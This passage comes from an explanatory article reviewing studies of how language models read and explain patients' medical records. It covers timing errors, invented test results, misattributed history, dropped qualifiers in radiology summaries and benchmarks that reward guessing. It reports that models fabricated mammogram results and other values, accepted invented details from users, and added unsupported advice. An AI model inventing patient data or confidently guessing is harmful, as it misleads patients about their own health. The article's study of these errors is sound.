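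| Overall harm, clinicians | 0.72 | 0.87 | 0.82 |

The record made answers more helpful. One question, "How can I stop feeling dizzy?", was paired with the record of a woman who was 13 weeks pregnant and at risk of a miscarriage. Without the record, Gemini gave sensible general advice about sitting down and drinking water, but its list of danger signs left out bleeding. With the record, it advised her to contact her obstetrician immediately or go to the emergency room if the dizziness came with more vaginal bleeding.

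Gemini received detailed guidance on how to answer only when it also had the record, so part of the gain could have come from the guidance. Sayres and colleagues checked this by giving it similar guidance without a record. That raised the judge's average from 0.18 to 0.26, while the summary raised it to 0.93, so most of the improvement came from the record.

The clinicians found the full notes no more helpful than the summary. The difference between 0.53 and 0.49 could easily be due to chance. The model judge rated the full notes above the summary and gave higher scores to everything that drew on the record. Because the error rates below come from the model judge, this disagreement is a reason to treat them with caution.

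The clinicians' ratings of overall harm did not improve significantly with either the summary or the full notes. The average with full notes was 0.82, which would mean that about one answer in seven was "potentially harmful" if every answer not rated "innocuous" received that label, the next mildest. Ratings of how likely harm was did improve significantly with full notes, averaging 0.90 compared with 0.77 for no record. One improved rating on 95 questions is weak evidence that connecting a record makes answers safer.

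### Old entries treated as current

The judge also looked for specific faults in each answer that drew on a record, and timing errors were the most common. It flagged them in 2.79% of answers based on the summary and 5.74% of those based on the full notes. These percentages are approximate, because the paper also gives counts of 69 and 162 answers, which would be 3.1% and 7.2% of 2,257. By either measure, the rate was at least twice as high with the full notes, probably because they contain hundreds of dates to confuse, while a short summary contains few.

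Gemini made these errors even though its instructions stated that the notes were in chronological order and that the question was about the present. In several of the published examples, the question also began with the day's date.

One patient asked in mid-November about the results of a culture taken the previous Saturday. Gemini correctly replied that the record did not contain them. It then used notes from August to explain the culture. A doctor had prescribed the antibiotic cefdinir that month for an abscess in the patient's armpit, and Gemini described it as a drug "you are currently taking", although the course would have ended months before. The patient was also on Humira, which suppresses the immune system, so wrongly believing they were already taking an antibiotic could have delayed treatment.

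In another case, Gemini presented outdated drug changes from a hospital stay as current. A patient asked in July whether to have blood tests before a September appointment. In May, while the patient was in hospital for a broken hip, doctors had replaced the patient's blood pressure drugs with metoprolol and losartan. Notes from June and July showed that the patient had gone back to the earlier drugs. Gemini described its answer as based on records "through May 2020" and gave the hospital's changes as a reason to ask about new tests. The suggestion to ask was harmless, but a patient who believed the explanation might have wondered which pills to take.

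Gemini also miscalculated intervals. A pregnant woman asked on February 11 whether she could take sinus medication, and the answer put her at about 18 to 19 weeks. Her record contained two entries about the length of the pregnancy, neither of which gives that figure:

- 8 weeks and 6 days on January 24, which makes 11 weeks and 3 days on February 11
- 10 weeks and 6 days on January 1, which makes 16 weeks and 5 days on February 11

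The entries also conflict, since the pregnancy appears to be two weeks shorter on the later date. An ultrasound may have led someone to revise the estimate, in which case 11 weeks is the better figure. Gemini mentioned neither the conflict nor the possible revision. Its main advice, to avoid decongestants because of her high blood pressure, did not depend on the week, so the mistake probably did little harm. A similar mistake could matter more for a question about a drug that is safe only in part of a pregnancy.

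More notes can also prevent a timing error. An 88-year-old woman reported a blood pressure of 80/47 and a lack of energy. Her summary said she had started blood pressure medication in March, so Gemini suggested that the medication might be lowering her pressure too much. The full notes showed that her doctor had stopped the drug, amlodipine, in July because her pressure was already too low. With those notes, Gemini pointed out that her pressure had stayed low without the drug and discussed other causes.

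### Contradictions and gaps

The full notes increased some kinds of error and reduced others. The table shows how often the judge flagged each of four faults in answers to the phone questions, which are the closest in the study to what these patients really asked.

| Fault flagged by the judge | With summary | With full notes |
|---|---|---|
| Misunderstood the timeline | 4.75% | 6.33% |
| Did not point out a contradiction | 1.31% | 3.17% |
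| Did not point out missing data | 1.19% | 0.83% |
| Did not focus on the most relevant facts | 1.54% | 0.58% |

The full notes had fewer gaps for Gemini to overlook and made it more likely to find the patient's main problem, but they also contained more conflicting statements. The percentages cover all answers, including those for which the record held no relevant contradiction, so when there was one, Gemini must have missed it more than 3% of the time.

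Some of the contradictions Gemini missed were inside a single record, such as a physical examination that did not fit the symptoms in the same note, or a body mass index that did not match the description of the patient's weight. Gemini also accepted heights and weights that changed by impossible amounts between visits. These were ordinary data-entry mistakes, but Pan and colleagues saw the same weakness when they planted impossible values in exam questions.

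Two accurate entries can also reveal a risk only when they are read together. In an answer about possible bronchitis, Gemini cited the patient's history of blood clots and use of a combined contraceptive pill as reasons to see a doctor in person. Every statement about the patient was grounded in the record, and the clinicians agreed that Gemini had found the right facts. But the answer did not highlight the most important conclusion. The clinicians pointed out that this type of pill raises the risk of clots, so a patient with that history should probably not be taking it.

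Gemini handled some conflicts well. A woman asked for an alternative to the seizure drug Keppra because it made her drowsy. Gemini's answer, based on her full notes, noted that her latest neurology note did not list Keppra and that she had at first preferred not to start seizure medication. It also included advice in case she had since started the drug. An answer like this lets the patient correct the record or the chatbot if either is out of date.

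Of the errors in handling flawed records, the clinicians most often flagged failures to notice contradictions and gaps. The judge's instructions required answers to distinguish "your record shows no sign of this" from "your record doesn't cover this", because a patient who asks whether a symptom is dangerous can easily take the absence of a finding to mean that the symptom is harmless. In a few answers, Gemini filled a gap with an invented result.

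### Missed history and tunnel vision

Gemini sometimes did not use relevant entries that were in the record. One question was about the common signs of syphilis. The patient's record showed a possible exposure to the disease in an earlier year, which could be a reason to test, but Gemini's answer did not mention the exposure. In other answers, Gemini ignored a major operation, or that the patient was pregnant or in hospice care. It also recommended physical therapy to a woman whose notes recorded that she had found it useful but had stopped because it "got expensive".

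Patients would notice some of these omissions more easily than others. The woman who had given up physical therapy would probably notice the bad fit, but someone who had forgotten an old exposure to syphilis would not.

Gemini could also rely too heavily on the patient's history. For the question "How do you treat skin redness?", it considered only conditions that matched the patient's summary: hand dermatitis, allergic reactions and lymphedema (swelling caused by poor fluid drainage). The clinicians rated this answer potentially harmful because it left out other causes and did not clearly tell the patient to see a doctor for a diagnosis. New redness might be an infection unrelated to these conditions. A generic answer written without the record would have covered more possibilities.

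The same narrowness appeared with the full notes. When a patient asked about care after a shave biopsy, where a doctor slices off a thin piece of skin, Gemini based its answer on a biopsy from three years earlier. The clinicians thought the patient was probably asking about a more recent one, because the patient had seen doctors several times since then. The newer biopsy was probably not in the notes, and Gemini used the closest match instead of asking which biopsy the patient meant.

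### Limits of the Google study

Sayres and colleagues compared the answers with the record but could not ask the patients whether the record was right. They therefore found timing errors only where another entry or simple arithmetic revealed the mistake. They would have accepted an answer based on an outdated entry that nobody had corrected.

The choice of questions may also have lowered the error rates. The researchers removed chatbot questions that clashed with the record's timeline, such as one about a drug a doctor had discontinued. This made the questions more realistic in one way, but real patients do get dates wrong and ask about drugs they no longer take. But the patients in the study were also older than the US population and probably sicker, and their longer histories may have produced more errors than a typical user's record would.

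The error counts depend on a model judge that the paper does not name. At the 5.74% rate, the 95 questions clinicians reviewed would contain only five or six timing errors, too few to check the judge's count. A judge that has to read the same 77,000 words as Gemini may also miss the same line Gemini missed, and so undercount omissions.

Sayres and colleagues gave Gemini all the notes at once, with instructions written for the study, rather than testing a product. Connected apps pass on only some of the record, so they may avoid some of these errors but add others by leaving out an important entry. The study also did not include PDFs, photographs or pasted text.

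Newer models still have this problem. *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care* (2026) tested models including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.1 on cancer patients' treatment, side effects and follow-up, and scored errors and omissions separately. Every model failed some of the study's criteria.

### Finding facts in Finnish hospital records

Judging whether a long answer used a record well involves a lot of opinion. A narrower test is to ask a model for facts that have one right answer. In *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records*, Saukkoriipi, Hernandez and colleagues (2026) gave models the records of 183 patients who had been screened, investigated or treated for breast cancer. The records covered a median of 14 years. A cancer specialist had answered up to 21 questions about each patient, such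 as which breast had the cancer and how large the tumor was, for a total of 1,664 questions.

The models received the whole record, mostly in Finnish, and a list of possible answers. Most questions were about events from 2015 onward, so the models had to ignore older episodes in the text. A simple program that picked the answer option mentioned most often in the record was right only 45% of the time.

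The best model, Llama-3.1-70B, answered 95.3% correctly. The specialist then reviewed the 78 answers that the automatic grading had marked wrong:

- 48 contained a clinically significant error, one that could affect diagnosis, treatment or other care
- 15 contained a minor error
- 15 were in fact correct

The clinically significant errors make up 2.9% of all answers, which is a low rate for a single question, but patients rarely ask only one. The study had about nine questions per patient. If errors were independent, the chance of at least one significant error in nine answers would be about 23% (1 − 0.971^9). Errors probably cluster in the most confusing records, which would make the share of patients affected smaller.

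Timing was again a weak point. The models had their lowest average accuracy, 63%, on whether the patient had received drug treatment before surgery. Individual models ranged from 5% to 99%. To answer this question, a model has to find the dates of the treatment and the operation, often in different parts of the record, and put them in order. The models did well on facts that a pathology report states directly, such as the side of the tumor.

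The best model was slightly less accurate on longer records, scoring 96.4% on the shortest quarter and 93.8% on the longest. The two groups of patients also differed, so length may not be the whole cause. Accuracy fell much further when a record exceeded the amount of text a model could accept, from 93% to 6% for one Finnish-language model. Current chatbots accept far more text than that model, but an app that trims a long record to fit can cut out the answer in the same way.

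Saukkoriipi and colleagues also asked every question in two wordings with the same meaning. In 35 pairs, the best model answered one wording correctly and the other wrongly. In 16 of these, 0.96% of all pairs, the wrong answer was a clinically significant error. The researchers had switched off the randomness chatbots normally use, so the wording alone caused the change. Patients can therefore expose an error by asking again in different words, although two matching answers may both be wrong.

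When the specialist answered the questions again two months later, only 87% of the answers were the same. Saukkoriipi and colleagues dropped the other questions, which was reasonable because they had no reliable answer to score against. But the record was probably vague or contradictory on those questions, so the 95.3% applies to the clearer part of these records. The test was also easier than a patient's conversation because the questions came from professionals and included the answer options, and the records were short. Half had fewer than 1,800 words, less than a third of the midpoint in the Google study. However, the models were older and smaller than those behind today's leading chatbots.

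### Two reporters and ChatGPT

Neither study tested ChatGPT with a patient's connected record, but Geoffrey Fowler of The Washington Post tried this with his own in January 2026, using the trial version. According to his account in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), ChatGPT first gave him an F for heart health, using only data from his devices. After he connected his medical records, the grade rose to a D. The records included his weight, blood pressure and cholesterol, but ChatGPT still based much of its negative assessment on a measurement from his Apple Watch. Fowler showed the analysis to the cardiologist Eric Topol, who was appalled.

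This fault resembles one that the Google study's judge flagged, a lack of focus on the most relevant facts. Blood pressure and cholesterol are established measures of heart risk, and a watch reading should not have outweighed them. OpenAI told Fowler that it could not reproduce the "wild swings" he had seen, according to iDrop News' *The Perils of Handing Your Health Data to ChatGPT*. Fowler was one person using an early version, and a single letter grade is a poor way to express heart risk anyway.

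Amanda Caswell describes an error with a different cause in Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT told me I was pregnant. It was dead wrong*. She told ChatGPT about irregular periods, night sweats, mood swings and exhaustion, and it replied that she was probably in the first three months of pregnancy. She was actually in perimenopause, the years of hormonal change before menopause, and her husband had had a vasectomy. The article appeared just after Health in ChatGPT launched and discusses it, but Caswell says she typed in her symptoms the week before, and she mentions no connected record. Her case therefore shows ChatGPT drawing a hasty conclusion from a few symptoms and is not evidence that the health feature misreads records.

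A connected record might have helped her, since it would normally include her age and perhaps earlier visits about the same symptoms. It probably would not have included her husband's vasectomy, which belongs in his record, but ChatGPT could have learned of it by asking whether she might be pregnant.

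## Values and findings that are not in the record

Patients often ask about things their record doesn't contain, such as a scan at another hospital or a test the laboratory hasn't finished. The right answer is that the information is missing. Models sometimes produce made-up information instead, such as a blood pressure reading that looks just like a real one.

In Sayres and colleagues' study of Gemini and patients' notes, one question was about mammogram results that were not in the patient's record. Gemini responded that the results were missing when it had the full notes, but gave made-up results when it had only the short summary.

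### How a question draws out an invented result

The summary given to Gemini had no place for test results, so it couldn't show whether the patient had ever had a mammogram. But the question was worded as if results existed.

A language model can invent a result because it produces likely text, and in ordinary writing a question about someone's mammogram results usually leads to a description of them. An answer that opens with "Your mammogram showed" then needs a finding to complete the sentence. If the input contains none, the model can still produce one, because it has learned from its training data what such findings look like. Invented findings are most likely to be common ones, so they tend to be unremarkable and hard to spot.

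The full notes, which averaged about 13,000 words, describe visits and tests one by one. This probably made it easier for Gemini to detect that the mammogram wasn't among them.

Gemini's instructions may also have contributed to the made-up result. Gemini was instructed to explain what was missing when the record could not answer a question, but also to begin with a direct answer and "not evade the question." The instructions were the same for the summary and the full notes, so they can't explain why only one answer went wrong. Sayres and colleagues did not test whether Gemini would have invented less without the instructions to be direct.

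Roustan and Bastardot (2025), in *The Clinicians' Guide to Large Language Models*, also attribute hallucinations to models picking probable words, which makes accuracy a by-product. But they wrongly claim that a model chooses each word by looking only at the one before it. The models behind today's chatbots can draw on everything in their input. If they couldn't, adding the full notes would not have helped.

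### Why training favors a guess

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) attribute language models' tendency to guess to the two main stages of training. Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI.

In the first stage of training, a model learns the patterns in a huge body of text. Models rarely misspell words because spelling follows patterns. A person's birthday doesn't follow from anything else, so a model learns it only if the date appears often enough in the text. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong.

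Their mathematical argument starts from the idea that producing a true statement is at least as hard as recognizing one. Imagine using the model to sort statements into true and false, when half of them are true. If wrong answers far outnumber right ones and the model's probabilities fit its training text, then:

share of wrong statements the model produces ≥ about 2 × share of statements it sorts wrongly

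A model can only guess when it has to sort true statements from false ones about a birthday it has never seen. It gets about half the statements wrong, so nearly all the birthdays it produces will be wrong. Kalai and colleagues use this to predict that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a model fresh from the first stage of training should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

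A patient's results are much like birthdays, though the paper doesn't discuss medical records. A model can use general medical knowledge to tell which potassium values are common, but not whether this patient's was 4.1 or 4.4. If the number isn't in the input, the model can only guess.

None of this makes hallucinations inevitable. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program would never hallucinate if it answered only the questions on a fixed list and responded "I don't know" to all others. Developers also use the second stage of training partly to reduce false statements. But according to the paper, developers judge their models by tests that reward guessing.

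Suppose a model knows the answers to 70 of the 100 questions on a test, and its best guess on each of the other 30 has a 20% chance of being right. If it guesses on all 30, it will get about 6 right and 24 wrong. The table compares its score with that of an equally knowledgeable model that answers "I don't know" to all 30.

| Points for a wrong answer | Model that guesses | Model that admits it doesn't know |
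|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76 | 70 |
| −1 | 52 | 70 |
| −3 | 4 | 70 |

The first row shows the usual way of scoring. The guessing model scores six points higher, although it made 24 false statements and the other model made none. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten widely used tests they examined give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, can give partial credit, but its scale may still rate "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains a hallucination.

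Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold, *t*, in each question and to subtract *t* ÷ (1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. A model with probability *p* of being right can then expect this score from answering:

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t* ÷ (1 − *t*)

The expected score for answering is above zero, the score for "I don't know", only when *p*, the probability that the answer is correct, is greater than the confidence threshold *t*. A threshold of 50% means a penalty of 1 point for a wrong answer, and 90% means a penalty of 9. For 75%, the paper gives a penalty of 2, but its formula gives 3. When a model only has to copy a value from a record, a very high threshold makes sense, because a patient can look up a missing value but may act on a false one.

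The paper proves that guessing raises scores on these tests. It doesn't measure how much the tests have shaped any particular model, and developers can also train for other goals. An accuracy score doesn't show how readily a model guesses. Suppose two models each answer 70 of 100 questions correctly. On the remaining 30, the first guesses wrong 60% of the time and the second 4% of the time, and otherwise they admit that they don't know. Both score 70, but the first gives 18 false answers and the second about one.

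Guessing on a general-knowledge test is different from inventing a patient's results, because a model that guesses freely on the test may still detect that a lab result is missing from a document it has been given.

### Fabrication and misattribution

The mammogram is a fabrication because nothing in the record corresponds to it. Gemini also fabricated blood pressures, lab values, symptoms and entire diagnostic histories. It tended to invent these histories when it had only the summary and was asked about results that the summary left out.

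In a misattribution, the information is real but the model attaches it to the wrong person, date or drug. Gemini mixed up the dates of visits, confused medications and attributed conditions listed under family history to the patients themselves. The family history error can easily happen with entries like those for one 88-year-old woman, whose summary lists "Colonoscopy (2011), Hysterectomy, Stroke (Mother)" among her past conditions. Only the word "Mother" shows that the stroke wasn't hers.

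A misattributed stroke is harder to catch by searching the record than an invented mammogram result, because the word "stroke" is in the record. But the patient would know at once that she hadn't had a stroke, while she might assume that the mammogram results had come in.

The study's model judge flagged answers with statements about the patient that the record did not support. The count of flagged answers combines fabrications, misattributions and a few miscalculations, such as a wrong total dose.

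| Source of the question | With summary | With full notes |
|---|---|---|
| Phone calls to the care team | 3.33% | 1.83% |
| Web searches | 1.93% | 2.30% |
| Common chatbot requests | 2.02% | 1.93% |

The full notes made a clear difference only for the phone questions, where the number of flagged answers fell from about 28 to 16 out of 854. Patients who phone their care team often want to know about a particular result or drug, and the full notes are more likely to contain it. But Sayres and colleagues cut off each record at the date of the call, so a result the patient was waiting for might be missing. A web search such as "Is snoring unhealthy?" doesn't depend on a specific result, so the extra notes add nothing the answer needs and give the model more details to mix up. So few answers were flagged that some of these differences could be due to chance.

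### False details that come from the user

The patient who asked about the mammogram may have said only true things. But patients sometimes misremember the name of a test or misunderstand what a doctor told them, and a model may base its explanation on the mistake.

Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable*, tested six models on 300 medical cases, each containing one invented detail. They ran each case through every model under three conditions, which gave 5,400 answers, and counted an answer as a hallucination if it elaborated on the invented detail. The invented details included a blood test called "serum neurostatin" and a symptom called "cardiac spiral sign", according to HealthDay's *AI Chatbots Easily Misled by Fake Medical Info*. One answer described the nonexistent Helkand disease as a rare genetic disorder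 that causes diarrhea and poor absorption of food.

The models did this in 50% to 82% of cases, depending on the model and the condition. A warning in the prompt lowered the average from 66% to 44%. For GPT-4o, the best of the six, the rate fell from 53% to 23%. Turning off the randomness in the models' word choice made no significant difference, so these were not just chance errors that a second attempt would correct.

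A newer model, GPT-5, did no better without a warning. In *New Model, Old Risks* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025), it accepted or elaborated on the invented detail in 65% of runs, but one warning prompt cut this to less than 8%. *GPT-5*, OpenAI's own account of the model's safety tests, reports "significant advances in reducing hallucinations". Both findings can be true, because a model may invent fewer details itself and still accept those a user invents. The large effect of the warning suggests that GPT-5 could often recognize the false detail but did not challenge it by default. GPT-5 is now more than a year old, so its rate can't represent the models patients use today.

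The test also differs from what patients do. Omar and colleagues used things that don't exist, and the model had only its general knowledge to check them against. A patient is more likely to ask about something real that isn't in their record, such as a lung nodule when the scan report describes none. A model that has the report can check the question against it, which should make the mistake easier to catch. Without the report, the mistake may be harder to catch than an invented disease, because lung nodules are common and the question looks ordinary.

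False details can also come from the record itself. Models tend to treat confident clinical language as true without checking the content, according to a trade outlet's report (HLTH, 2026) on later work by Omar and the AI researcher Eyal Klang at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital system. Clinical notes are full of such language. For example, a doctor may write "possible asthma", and the word "possible" may be lost after the note has been copied several times. A model is then likely to accept asthma as an established diagnosis.

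Patients can add their own warning, such as asking the model to flag anything that isn't in the record. The GPT-5 result suggests this is worth doing, but it won't always work. DeepSeek-V3 guessed at a birthday despite being instructed to give it only if known, and Gemini invented mammogram results despite instructions to explain what was missing.

### What a hallucination rate counts

Published hallucination rates for medical summaries range from 1.47% to 61.6%, according to *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* (2026), a checklist for reporting studies of these summaries. The studies differ in their models, tasks and units of measurement. For the same summaries, a rate per sentence will nearly always be much lower than a rate per summary.

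In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (2025), Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues had GPT-4 write clinical notes from transcripts of 25 mock consultations with family doctors. They did this with 18 different set-ups, which produced 450 notes. Two doctors compared every sentence of each note with the transcript, and a senior clinician settled disagreements. Of 12,999 sentences, 191 (1.47%) contained something the transcript did not support. The reviewers rated 84 of these as major, meaning the error could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment if nobody corrected it.

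Fabrications made up 43% of the hallucinations. Another 30% were negations, which contradicted what someone had said in the consultation. Major hallucinations were most common in the plan, the part of the note that sets out what should happen next.

The notes averaged about 29 sentences. If each sentence has a 1.47% chance of containing a hallucination, and the errors are independent, the chance that a note contains at least one is:

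1 − (1 − 0.0147)^29 ≈ 35%

So the same error rate can be stated as an error in one sentence in 68 or in one note in three. The next table applies the calculation to texts of other lengths.

| Length of the text | At least one hallucination | At least one major hallucination |
|---|---|---|
| 10 sentences | 14% | 6% |
| 29 sentences | 35% | 17% |
| 60 sentences | 59% | 32% |

The true share of notes with a hallucination was probably below 35%, because the errors were not independent. In one set-up, GPT-4 first listed the facts from the consultation and then wrote the note from that list. Those 25 notes contained 54 hallucinations, more than a quarter of the total. In another set-up, 25 notes contained only three.

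The 1.47% is an average over good and bad instructions, so the figure for any single product may differ. The set-ups in the paper include one in which clinicians wrote the notes and one that started from a note with known errors. The preprint, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2024), lists most of the researchers as staff of Tortus AI, a London company, and the first prompts they tested came from that company's product. GPT-4 is now an old model, and it was writing notes for doctors from a conversation, not explaining a record to a patient.

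The choice of unit also affects the comparison between hallucinations and omissions. Asgari and colleagues report an omission rate of 3.45%, a little over twice the hallucination rate. But the omission rate is a share of the 49,590 sentences in the transcripts, while the hallucination rate is a share of the much smaller number of sentences in the notes. The notes averaged 3.8 omissions and 0.4 hallucinations each, a ratio of nine to one. While 44% of hallucinations were major, compared with 17% of omissions, major omissions still outnumbered major hallucinations by 286 to 84. Asgari and colleagues cite an earlier study that found about one error and four omissions in the average note written by a person.

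Hallucination rates look much worse when counted by summary. The medical news site MDedge reported that in 2024 the clinical AI company Mendel found at least one hallucination in almost every summary of a medical record by GPT-4o or Llama 3. Most of each summary could still have been correct. If each sentence had an independent 3% chance of containing a hallucination, 95% of 100-sentence summaries would contain at least one.

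Many studies don't count hallucinations. *Generative large language models in the clinical management of Alzheimer's disease* (Adiniaev, Omar and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 11 studies of language models in dementia care, and only two counted them. In one, models had to find patients' scores on a standard test of memory and thinking in about 700 clinical notes. GPT-4 invented three scores and the older Llama 2 invented 27, or roughly 0.4% and 4% of the notes. The comparison favored GPT-4 because the researchers had made the answer key by correcting its output. In the other study, clinicians found no fabrications in 60 answers that ChatGPT gave to caregivers' posts on Reddit, but those answers did not depend on a medical record, so ChatGPT had no patient values to misreport.

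A plain count gives every hallucination the same weight, whatever the unit. Allaf and Ozcan (2026) object to this in *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, which tests five models on 100 orthodontics questions, 45 of which name something that doesn't exist. They sort the errors by what a clinician who believed them might do, since a made-up reference and a made-up treatment protocol have different consequences. Errors about a patient's record also differ in their consequences. Wael Salloum, a cofounder of Mendel, told MDedge about summaries that gave "no known drug allergies" for patients who did have drug allergies. In a per-sentence count, that error counts the same as a wrong date for an old flu shot.

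## Rewriting reports in plain language

An explanation can mislead a patient by leaving out a word. In the scan report sentence "Mild gallbladder wall thickening, with no evidence of cholecystitis," most patients will need a translation of "cholecystitis", which means inflammation of the gallbladder. Few need a translation of "mild" or "no evidence", but patients need those words to judge how much to worry. A chatbot that rewrites the report in plain language can translate "cholecystitis" correctly and still omit these qualifiers, the words that describe the severity, location or certainty of a finding.

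The table changes one qualifier at a time. The next steps are for a patient who feels well. Anyone with a fever and severe pain under the right ribs needs urgent care regardless of the report's findings.

| What changes | The report reads | Sensible next step |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Mild gallbladder wall thickening, with no evidence of cholecystitis | Mention it at the next routine visit |
| Severity | **Severe** gallbladder wall thickening, with no evidence of cholecystitis | Call the doctor soon to look for a cause, such as liver or heart disease |
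| Certainty | Mild gallbladder wall thickening, **cannot exclude** cholecystitis | Ask within days whether another test is needed |
| Certainty | Mild gallbladder wall thickening, **suspicious for** cholecystitis | Speak to a doctor the same day |
| Location | Mild thickening **adjacent to** the gallbladder, with no evidence of cholecystitis | Ask which organ is affected |

The plain sentence "Your gallbladder wall is thickened" is true of the first four versions and fully grounded in them, but a patient who reads it can't tell whether to wait for the next checkup or call the doctor today.

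Models also swap qualifiers in real records. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* describes a tool that summarizes patients' charts for doctors. In one summary, the tool changed "moderate" to "severe" when describing a patient's aortic stenosis, a narrowing of the valve through which blood leaves the heart. Doctors usually monitor moderate stenosis but consider replacing the valve when it is severe. The summary's reader was a physician who could check the chart.

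### Changing a word to see whether it survives

Errors like these are hard to count because a radiology report has no official plain-language version to compare a summary with. In *Adversarial Evaluation of Large Language Models for Patient-Friendly Radiology Report Summarization*, Paschali, Aali and colleagues (2026) at Stanford University instead changed specific words in real reports and checked whether the summaries reflected the changes. In the gallbladder sentence, for example, they replaced "mild" with "severe" and "no evidence" with "cannot exclude". The summary passed this test, telling the patient about severe thickening and about inflammation that the scan could not rule out.

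They started with 13,801 CT and MRI reports and used only the impression, the short section in which the radiologist states the main conclusions. They also built a dictionary of 247 terms, each with about four alternatives that would change a report's meaning, and had a radiologist validate it. A program then altered the reports in two ways:

- **Substitution** swapped one term, up to four terms or up to 16 terms. It could also change measurements, for example from 1.5 cm to 3.3 mm.
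- **Removal** deleted the point with the most medical terms, or up to three such points.

For the main test, Paschali and colleagues drew 300 reports at random and altered each in five ways, with three levels of substitution and two of removal. Six models summarized the original and every altered version using two prompts, giving 300 × 6 × 2 × 5 = 18,000 comparisons.

GPT-5 was the model judge. It agreed with two radiologists about as often as they agreed with each other, and that agreement was only moderate. It counted a summary as faithful if the summary preserved every fact the program had left unchanged, including the condition, location, severity and certainty. It counted a hallucination if the summary added a finding, description or recommendation. The ranges in the table cover the two prompts.

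| Model | Faithful, terms swapped | Faithful, points removed | Hallucination, terms swapped | Hallucination, points removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 85–86% | 94–95% | 28–30% | 14–18% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70–76% | 88–91% | 35–36% | 23–28% |
| MedGemma | 67–71% | 83–87% | 41–42% | 23–28% |

MedGemma is a medical model from Google with downloadable weights. Two much smaller general models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3, were faithful less than half the time when terms had changed, and hallucinated in 61% to 71% of summaries.

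One prompt asked only for a patient-friendly summary. The other told the model to act as a medical communication specialist, avoid alarming language and be "honest but reassuring where appropriate". Averaged over all the models, the longer prompt made no significant difference to faithfulness, certainty or hallucinations, even though reassurance could easily turn "severe" into something milder. The longer prompt made Claude Sonnet 4.5 more faithful but Qwen 3 worse on every measure, so a patient can't assume that a longer, more careful request will produce a more accurate summary.

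### Which words went missing

Paschali and colleagues also counted how often a substituted term made no visible difference to the summary.

| Term | Missed by GPT-5-mini | Missed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Anatomy | 23.7% | 26.6% |
| Certainty words | 22.3% | 19.6% |
| Severity and other descriptive words | 21.2% | 23.6% |
| Pathology (names of diseases and abnormalities) | 8.1% | 11.7% |
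| "Suspicious" | 52.2% | 58.7% |
| "Adjacent" | 26.9% | 32.1% |
| "Substantial" | 23.7% | 26.8% |

The models did best on pathology, which contains much of the vocabulary that patients find hardest, and worse on ordinary words such as "substantial".

Most misses probably happen because the summary left out the changed detail or described it too vaguely. The model summarized each version separately, so a miss doesn't mean that it failed to spot an edit. In one case, the program changed enlarged lymph nodes beside the right lung from "mild" to "marked". Claude Sonnet 4.5's summary mentioned only "enlarged lymph nodes near your right lung", which fits both versions. The judge still scored this summary as faithful, because that score covers only the facts that the program did not change. The faithfulness figures therefore don't count every lost qualifier.

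Losing the word "suspicious" is particularly bad because when a radiologist calls a lung nodule "suspicious for malignancy", the patient needs prompt tests for cancer. A patient who reads only about "a small spot on your lung" would not know that. But the 52.2% comes from only 46 substitutions, so the true rate could plausibly be between 38% and 66%. The matching method may also have raised the figure. A program searched the judge's list of changes for the dictionary term, allowing for little more than plurals and similar endings. It could have recorded a miss if a summary changed "suspicious" to "worrying" and the judge listed "worrying".

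### What the summaries added

The hallucinations were mostly different from the invented test results described earlier. Two radiologists read 105 of GPT-5-mini's summaries, all written with the short prompt. At least two of the three assessors, counting GPT-5, found a hallucination in 66 of them. Paschali and colleagues sorted the 100 hallucinations in these summaries by hand:

- 45 were follow-up recommendations that the report did not support
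- 15 were added reasoning
- 12 were added words about certainty
- 11 were other added details
- 9 were invented descriptions, such as a severity
- 6 were invented locations
- 2 were invented pathology

The errors were added advice, not invented anatomy. GPT-5-mini gave it by default, since the short prompt didn't ask for any. Some of this advice may have been harmless, such as a suggestion to discuss the result with a doctor. But "You will need another scan in six months" could be harmful if the doctor wants one in six weeks, or none at all. The published categories don't separate harmless advice from harmful advice.

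The 66 summaries are 63% of the sample, about twice the rate that GPT-5 found for the same model in the main test. One possible reason is that GPT-5 was told not to count anything that also appeared in one of the other versions it was comparing. If GPT-5-mini gave the same unsupported advice before and after the alteration, GPT-5 might not have counted it.

These figures are not error rates for ordinary use, because the reports were deliberately altered. Some had up to 16 substitutions, and the odds of a hallucination were nearly twice as high with 16 as with one. Some substitutions, such as replacing a blood clot with a collapsed part of the lung, also produced odd reports, and a model might reasonably reword a sentence that makes little sense. A report with a point removed looks more normal, so GPT-5-mini's 14% to 18% may be closer to the rate in everyday use. But Paschali and colleagues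 did not score summaries of unaltered reports, so the study has no baseline. It also used models from 2025.

A report's length may matter too. The odds of a faithful summary were about four times as high for the CT reports as for the MRI reports, which were more than twice as long. The MRI scans also covered different parts of the body, so length may not fully explain the difference.

### Errors in ordinary reports

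Studies of unaltered reports find fewer errors. *Large language models for simplifying radiology reports* (Alabed, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) combined 38 studies with 12,922 simplified reports. The pooled error rate was 7.2%, counting anything inaccurate, missing or invented. The rate of clinically significant errors was 0.9%, or about one report in 110, but only two studies measured this. Nearly all the studies used OpenAI's models, many of them now old. Clinicians rated GPT-4's accuracy at 4.8 out of 5, compared with 4.1 for the older GPT-3.5, so newer models probably make fewer errors.

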